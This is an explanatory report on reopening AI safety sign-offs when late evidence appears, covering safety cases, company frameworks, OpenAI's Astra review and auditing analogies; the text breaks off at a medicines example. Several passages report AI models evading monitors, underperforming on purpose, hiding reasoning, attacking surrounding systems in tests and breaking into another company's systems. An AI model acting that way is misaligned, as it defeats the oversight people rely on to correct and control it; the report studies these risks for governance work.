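# Revising an AI model's safety sign-off when new evidence appears around release

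## What a safety sign-off certifies and why evidence arrives after it

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by authorized people that an AI model may be released to users under stated conditions. Usually the company that built the model makes this decision, but sometimes a regulator does. Late evidence is information about the model's safety that reaches those people after they have signed, either in the days before launch or in the first days of use. They can then reopen the sign-off, which means formally reconsidering it, and may then retract it. Auditors, medicines regulators and space agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI companies faced it several times in 2025 and 2026.

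Suppose a company finishes training a candidate model on 1 March. For two weeks, its staff run capability tests, which measure what the model can do, including potentially harmful tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software. From 15 March, a red team, whose job is to attack the system, spends a week testing the safeguards: the refusals trained into the model, the monitoring of accounts, and the classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. On 24 March, the reviewers meet to read the results, argue about two of them, and sign off that afternoon. The model launches on 31 March, and by 3 April it has many thousands of users for every tester. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company rolled back a faulty update to its GPT-4o model, describes a similar order for ChatGPT: automated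 tests on fixed question sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, then a trial with a small number of users before the full launch.

### What the signature covers

On 24 March, the reviewers approved one version of a model, with a particular set of safeguards, for a particular group of users, based on the evidence they had that day. That is less than a launch announcement tends to suggest. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as one it had "made safe for general use". By this description, the safety came from something Anthropic had done to the model, and it applied to a stated group, the general public.

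OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with nobody directing each step. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger protections built in layers of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection. Approval of such a model depends on those layers, so if one stops working, the sign-off loses part of its basis even though the model hasn't changed.

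Reviewers judge a model against the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards those risks require and who decides. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe the usual design: the company names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the protections required above it. Companies also revise their frameworks, not always openly. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions. One developer's threshold for AI-accelerated research had covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later wording covered only a model that "has been used" that way, and the developer's post about the revision described its definitions as "sharpened". Someone who reopens a sign-off months later may therefore be applying a different rule from the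 one the original reviewers used.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a single system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results, expert consultation and red-team reports. The scope specifies the system, its safeguards, who has access and when the case expires. The sketch allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Critics say safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues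 concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do.

### Three ways evidence comes late

Some late evidence concerns facts that were already true at sign-off but had gone unnoticed. In its 2026 risk report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. One error had exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, to the function that assigns rewards in training. Developers try to prevent this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good but is less informative to monitors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus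 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time.

Such a discovery is not necessarily damning. OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research concluded in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added.

The system can also change after the sign-off. A company can swap a classifier, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), connect a new tool or route requests to a different model, all under the same product name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well outsiders could track such changes at nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek had used the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it went through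 several versions. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the current model is the one in the published safety tests. The study covers only public disclosure, so the companies may keep good internal records, but if one forgets to retest after a change, outsiders are not in a position to point it out.

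A sign-off may also need review because circumstances have changed, even if the model has not. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the government acted three days after launch over a disputed jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Outside events can also cast doubt on an assumption that several companies share. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers created with AI among the developments that were forcing companies to rethink. A company that had approved its own model on the premise that AI could contribute little to such work would have had to re-examine that premise, even though its model was unchanged.

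The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A jailbreak found in the first week exploits a weakness that existed at approval, and only the knowledge of how to use it is new. The distinction is mainly useful for deciding what to check next. An overlooked training error casts doubt on the company's own records and tests, whereas a new attack method may put every model with similar safeguards at risk.

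### Why testing cannot finish before launch

New evidence can come from tests that were still running when the reviewers met, from outside testers with more time, from a competitor that finds a fault in its own model, from a government, or from users. More testing before release would catch some problems earlier, but *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains why it would not catch them all. Test methods are immature and the range of possible uses is enormous. Some dangers arise only when a released model interacts with other systems and faces determined attackers, and some harms take months to develop. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Capability also keeps growing after release, as users and researchers find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools, so some of the capabilities reviewers want to measure do not exist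 yet when they sign off.

Rare faults may appear only after release because users have far more conversations with a model than testers do. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. If users then have ten million conversations a day, they will encounter it about 100 times on the first day. Tests also measure only what their designers thought of. OpenAI's launch process in April 2025, for example, had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user.

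### What a reopening can end in

Reviewers who reopen a sign-off can confirm it, keeping the same conditions and recording why the new evidence did not change them. They can amend it, for example by requiring a stricter classifier. They can delay the launch, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and expanded its testing. They can restrict a model already in use, which O'Brien and colleagues say can be done by blocking certain users, capping the number of answers, filtering outputs or removing features, or forbidding certain uses. Or they can withdraw the model altogether. Delay, restriction and withdrawal count as retraction because they cancel the permission the reviewers originally gave.

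How many of these options remain depends on whether and how the model has been released. Before launch, all of them are available in some form, and withdrawing the model simply means not launching it. Once a company hosts the model for users, it can no longer delay the release. Users are exposed to the risk while reviewers deliberate, and customers have begun to build on a model the company might withdraw. But every request still passes through servers that the company or its partners control, so the company can add a filter the same night.

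The developer loses that control when it releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the model's parameters. It can stop offering the file and publish a better version, but it cannot reach the copies already downloaded, and anyone who runs one can leave out the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their scheme for this reason, calling the restrictions largely unenforceable there. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open model for more safety tests in July 2025, Samaa TV quoted him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The last useful moment to reopen an open model's sign-off is therefore before the upload.

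### Keeping a safety case current

Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to keep the safety case up to date after launch. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should continue measuring that share. The developer should also specify in advance which events, such as a new jailbreak, would force a revision. Buhl and colleagues left the question of when and how to revise the case to further research.

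The fullest answer to "how" covers one narrow kind of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. They estimate the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The risk the model adds is R with the model minus R without it.

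The calculation represents safeguards as the extra time, E(r), that an attacker who needs r harmful answers must spend getting around them. The red team measures E(r). When someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request, E(r) falls towards zero and p(t) rises to its value for a model without safeguards. The developer then recalculates R and compares it with the limit in the safety case.

In this scheme the red team keeps working after launch, for months if need be, and looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as real attackers would. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, cut access. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete collapse of the safeguards, risk crossed the limit after three months, so a month was soon enough. They call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain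 parameters, and both figures are illustrative. They also concede that a month is too slow where a jailbreak would let someone do great harm within days, and they offer no solution for such fast threats. Their method of setting the deadline can still be used in other cases, by working out how quickly harm could build up once the safeguards are gone.

Several proposals now address when to revise a sign-off. *R-BED* (2026) would give every approval an expiry date and conditions that void it. It separates calendar reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled retesting of controls and reassessment after an event, so that nobody has to rerun every test all the time. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for changes in capability, drift in behaviour and changes to a component. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a comparison of each version with the previous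 one, and timestamps on the evidence so that a reviewer can trace it to earlier versions.

It also helps if the safety case ties each claim to the assumptions it depends on, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends. In the paper's example, the data a system meets in operation shifts. The shift may not make the system unsafe, but it may invalidate the calibration behind one of its alarm thresholds. The reviewers then know less than they thought, but they haven't learned that the system is dangerous.

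Almost all of this is still theoretical. *R-BED* describes its protocol as a proposal and treats the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves for future work how monitoring results should change the probability that a safety case is right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring and review to keep its survey manageable.

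Two published examples leave unclear what evidence would require a safety case to be revised. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not establish whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and memory, or whether anyone had used it in the decision to deploy. The model card relied on the assumption that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers objected that the developer was working to improve several of the abilities the case said were missing, and they asked for a statement of what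 observed behaviour would make the case invalid. A company framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has the same gap. It states that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but does not give enough detail on what would make an update necessary.

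## How AI companies' safety frameworks reopen a decision, and what OpenAI did with Astra

When a safety case does not list the evidence that would overturn it, reviewers who receive late evidence have to rely on the company's safety framework. The current frameworks at three leading developers are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three cover in detail whether the company may release a model, but only briefly cover what it should do if that decision later looks wrong.

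The frameworks start from capability thresholds. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, at which a model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a Critical threshold, at which it opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

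Google DeepMind has similar Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. Anthropic also lists thresholds, but its main instrument is the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its released models and some that only its staff use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a reassessment | A new or changed deployment that existing reports don't cover; reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing | The calendar (every three to six months); a significantly more capable or riskier model | Meaningful new capabilities in a later version; monitoring after release may prompt an update |
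| Who must be told | Safety Advisory Group and company leadership; a board committee has "visibility" | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, after approval; at least 200 staff; the public, with redactions | An unnamed "appropriate governance function"; governments, as an aim, in serious cases |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust as well | The unnamed governance function |
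| Time limit | None for a decision | 30 days to publish certain analyses; none for a decision | None for a decision |
| The release meanwhile | Waits, if not yet launched; no rule for a launched model | Must wait only in two competitive situations | Waits, if not yet launched; no rule for a launched model |

### What the frameworks do with late evidence

OpenAI comes closest to having a real trigger for reopening a decision. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A serious jailbreak found in the first week would presumably qualify. So would some of OpenAI's own changes, such as letting customers retrain a model or releasing its weights, if they make the earlier reports inapplicable. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability testing as a lower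 bound on what a model can do, which gives it a reason to reassess the model when someone finds a better way of prompting it.

Anthropic mostly reviews risk on a schedule, through its Risk Reports. Between reports, it must do an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, or when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither condition covers a fault in a model it has already released. If its safeguards depart from what a Risk Report described, Anthropic promises to track and report the change, generally in the next report, which may be months away. It also promises to revisit some decisions to use models internally and ask whether they still seem reasonable in light of new information, but this promise does not extend to public releases.

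Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A version that was no more capable but easier to jailbreak would not meet these conditions. Evidence of the jailbreak would have to come through monitoring after release. The company "may" update its safety case in response, and material updates then go to the governance function.

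At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who make the final decision also run the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and can decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Google DeepMind does not identify its decision-makers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's updated framework, calls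 the new governance section "thin" and describes the framework as still dependent on internal judgment.

None of the three companies sets a deadline for deciding, whereas Clymer and colleagues gave their imaginary developer a one-month limit. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly, but sets no time limit for it. The 2025 version of its framework also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, so staff may have had less practice with the fast track. Anthropic's 30-day limit applies to publication and starts only when the company determines that an internal model is riskier, so taking three months to reach that decision would not breach it.

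The biggest gap is that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind requires any restriction on a model already in use while its safety is under review. Before launch, both companies hold back a model that has reached one of their thresholds until someone accepts the remaining risk. After launch, OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Legal duties partly fill this gap, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate governance document for them that covers incident response and reporting on models.

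Companies differ in whether their policies say when they would stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. METR found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only conditions on deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had only conditions on development, and Cohere had neither. These conditions commit a company to stop if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready, which is mostly a problem for models not yet released. METR compared nine elements of the policies, and none was a procedure for withdrawing a model in use. All twelve companies did have a procedure for updating the policy itself.

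### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

METR's count used the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that was in force in December 2025. In it, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

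Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research or influence the outcome. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't.

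Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though this promise lapses if it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until it matches their protections. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, it promises only to seriously consider a pause. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026).

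Critics objected to the change itself as much as to the new text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence published on the day of the release, Karnofsky (2026) argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got a different impression. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had created that impression by calling the policy an explicit commitment, and inviting the commenter to hold the company to it, in almost every conversation on the subject.

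The research organisation GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its researchers wrote that honesty about constraints was better than commitments Anthropic would not follow. They valued the new Risk Reports but noted that these still rest largely on self-reporting, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company. It is much weaker against holding a single release for a few weeks to check a new finding, because such a short delay is unlikely to let a careless rival take the lead. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise to hold releases for such checks, which would have been more useful for late evidence than the broader one.

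The other two companies also consider competitors. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it confirms this rigorously, publicly acknowledges that it is lowering them, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable.

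### Astra from the first doubts to launch

OpenAI's Critical threshold had never applied to one of its models before August 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had begun tightening security across its research. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved in the break-in.

In early August, OpenAI tested Astra's coding and cyber abilities over several days. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from the results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber risk, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

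A model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 6 August, OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but it acted because it could no longer rule out the possibility. That is a low bar for raising a rating, which is sensible for a risk this large.

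OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions through software tools, and planned outside tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. The company also told the US government, a step that a White House official described to Axios as voluntary and that the Preparedness Framework does not require. By 10 August, according to Axios, OpenAI was saying it would eventually release Astra, so it had announced the likely outcome well before finishing its review.

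OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements and continued. A "significant number" of other Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

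According to the same post, the monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

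This trigger is much better than anything in the framework because it has a condition, a deadline, named teams and a default of stopping. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The rule covers individual training and testing jobs inside the company, but the post does not extend it to decisions about releasing a model.

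On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, it formally designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The additional tests had removed most of the doubt about the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

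The case for release rested on several layers of protection. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with the other 8.5%, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account monitoring would stop some of them. But it shows why OpenAI needed the other layers, and why it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

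OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first finding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with it, describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests covering cyber and other risks. OpenAI had built the attacks in these tests to beat earlier models and expected those models to do worse, so comparisons with them need caution. If the 91.5% and 59% figures come from similar prompts, part of the gap reflects the choice of test. To avoid favouring Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. It also ran tests in which an attacker adapted over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in these tests too.

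The system card also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This weakens the monitors that read this reasoning, a safeguard OpenAI was relying on both inside the company and in the public release. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

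OpenAI answered that the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. In tests that gave the models an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging unless Astra recognised the tests. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how these tests related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision qualified evidence that OpenAI had used to support the release, and Astra stayed available.

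### How closely the pause followed the framework

OpenAI raised Astra's risk rating before release. Its posts do not describe anyone signing an approval for the launch and then withdrawing it. In early August, the launch date was still unclear and the public had no access to the model. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI would act on unwelcome results from its own tests, even at some disadvantage to itself, but weaker evidence that it would reverse a decision its executives had already signed when customers were depending on the product.

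For a Critical cyber model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause model development. OpenAI paused part of the work and let the rest continue under stricter controls.

OpenAI's decision not to stop all work on Astra can reasonably be defended. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. When OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach the threshold, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI introduced. The halt also lasts only until the company has specified suitable standards, so work that already met them could arguably continue. Stopping all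 work would also have stopped the tests and safety research that OpenAI needed to determine whether Astra had reached Critical.

The case against OpenAI is mostly about timing. On 7 August it was still putting the new controls in place, and on 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so some Astra work evidently continued while the standard was unfinished. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra came close to that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

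OpenAI probably met the purpose of the instruction while stretching its wording. A reader in 2025 would have expected "halt" to mean that work on the model stopped, and if OpenAI meant that only non-compliant work would stop, it should have written that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary published when this version of the framework came out, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". The test OpenAI applied on 1 September was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself raised the rating, wrote the new requirements and decided that it had met them. In its three announcements before launch, it did not say who made the decision or whether the board reviewed it.

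It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused. In its 1 September post, OpenAI said the two-week training pause came in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. In the same week as the first Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The Critical finding clearly led OpenAI to add further monitoring and stricter controls for Astra. But OpenAI was already slowing down after a public security failure, so the Astra case doesn't show how it would have responded to the same finding without that failure.

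Outside opinion was mostly favourable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that the pause was a positive sign. In her view, such pacing should give a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Anthropic said its own safeguards, if followed, made a similar pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. He also told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

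## How auditors and medicines regulators reopen a signed approval

OpenAI was still writing its rules for a Critical model while it reviewed Astra. Company auditors already have written rules for facts that emerge after they sign, whether before or after publication. European medicines regulation has a looser procedure, which the European Commission used in January 2025 on an Alzheimer's drug that the EU's expert committee had recommended eleven weeks earlier.

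### Before signing, before issue and after issue

A company's directors prepare its annual accounts, and an outside auditor checks them and signs a report giving an opinion on them. Investors and lenders rely on both. International Standard on Auditing 560 (ISA 560) sets out what the auditor must do about anything that happens, or comes to light, after the end of the year the accounts cover.

Countries adopt the standard with small changes. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), updated its version, *ISA (UK) 560* (2025), in September 2025. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 560, Subsequent Events* (2026), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It follows international revisions on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business. Most of its marked changes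 are to wording and cross-references, and they leave the rules on reopening unchanged.

Until the auditor signs, she has to search for new events. She asks the directors whether anything has happened since the year ended, reads the minutes of their meetings and any interim accounts, and finds out how the company identifies such events. She also gets a written statement that the accounts reflect all of them. She doesn't have to repeat work that has already settled a question. Readers can see from the date on her report when this search ended.

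Once she has signed, the auditor no longer has to search for new evidence, even though the company may not issue the accounts for another week or two. But if she learns of a fact that "may have caused" her to amend the report had she known it on the report's date, she must take it up. Both rules still apply after the company issues the accounts.

The word "may" means the auditor can act on a fact before she is confident that it changes her conclusion. Working that out is part of the reopening. She can also reopen her report without first admitting a mistake, because it does not matter whether she should have found the fact earlier.

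An auditor has no duty to search for new facts after signing her report, so she depends on other people to tell her about them. When a company hires her, its management agrees to pass on relevant facts it learns between that signing and the issue of the accounts. The auditing standard describes no such agreement for the time after issue, when she might first hear of a problem from a newspaper.

### What follows from a new fact

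The auditor discusses the fact with management and, where appropriate, the board. She determines whether the accounts need amending, but she cannot amend them herself. If changes are needed, she asks how management intends to make them.

If the company amends the accounts, the auditor audits the amendment, extends her search for other events up to the present, and issues a new report with a new date. If the old accounts are already in circulation, she also reviews what management has done to inform everyone who received them. Her new report must refer to the earlier one and to a note explaining the change.

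Searching everything again can be slow, so the standard lets the auditor limit her new search to the event that prompted the amendment, provided the law lets the directors limit the amendment to that event and they limit their own approval to it too. Her report then keeps its original date, which shows readers when she finished the main work, and adds a second date that applies only to the amended note. Australia does not allow this for audits under its Corporations Act, as the XRB notes in a comparison of the two countries' rules.

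Sometimes management refuses to amend accounts that the auditor thinks are wrong. If she has not yet handed over her report, she changes the opinion in it. If she has already handed it over, she tells the company not to issue the accounts. If the company issues them anyway, or refuses to correct accounts already in circulation, she must try to stop people relying on her report.

How she does that depends on national law. The New Zealand guidance suggests telling the company that it may no longer attach her report to the accounts, and notifying the relevant authority and everyone she knows is relying on the accounts. In the UK, she can speak at the company's annual general meeting but has no statutory right to write to the shareholders.

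Suppose a manufacturer ends its financial year on 31 December. The auditor signs her report on 6 March, and the company plans to issue its accounts on 20 March. On 11 March, the finance director learns that a customer owing £5 million has been insolvent since November and will pay nothing. The accounts include the debt in full and show a profit of £8 million. If the auditor had known this on 6 March, she might well have written a different report, so she has to act.

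The directors write off the debt, which cuts the profit to £3 million, and approve the amended accounts on 16 March. The auditor checks the write-off the same day. If the amendment covers only that debt, she can date her report "6 March, except as to Note 12, which is as of 16 March". Otherwise, she looks for other events since 6 March and re-dates the whole report.

The answer changes if the customer was sound in March and failed in May because its factory burned down after the auditor signed. According to the FRC, UK law has no provision for revising accounts in that situation. The auditor discusses with the directors whether to withdraw the accounts, and if they decline, she may take advice on whether she can withdraw her report.

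### Suspended reliance and faulty audits in the American rules

The American rule is *AS 2905*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It sets a lower threshold for investigating new information than for acting on it. An auditor who receives information that she would have investigated during the audit must find out, as soon as practicable, whether it is reliable and whether the facts existed when she signed her report. She then acts if the information would have affected the report and if people who would care about it are still relying on the accounts.

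The PCAOB also covers cases where the investigation will take a long time. If the accounts will probably need revising but nobody can yet say by how much, the company should immediately tell users not to rely on them, then issue revised accounts when the investigation ends. If the company refuses, the auditor notifies every member of its board and then, where applicable, regulators and known users. She must keep to the facts and not comment on anyone's motives. If the company has blocked her inquiry, she need not give details. She can simply say that she has received information that the company has not helped to check, and that her report can no longer be relied on if the information is true.

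Another rule, the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, takes effect on 15 December 2026 and covers faults in the audit itself. An auditor who discovers that she lacked enough evidence for her opinion must either gather it or act to prevent people from relying on her report, even if nothing new has emerged about the company.

Auditors may also have to look for the same fault in their other audits. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) voted to require this only where the fault left, or could leave, a conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. The change still needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies also have to decide whether to look for the same fault elsewhere when they learn that a test was broken, or that a training error like Anthropic's affected earlier models.

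### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that reduces the plaques of amyloid beta protein that form in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug company Eisai applied for EU authorisation on 9 January 2023, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024). Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the agency's committee for human medicines only advises. It assesses the evidence and gives an opinion to the European Commission, which makes the decision.

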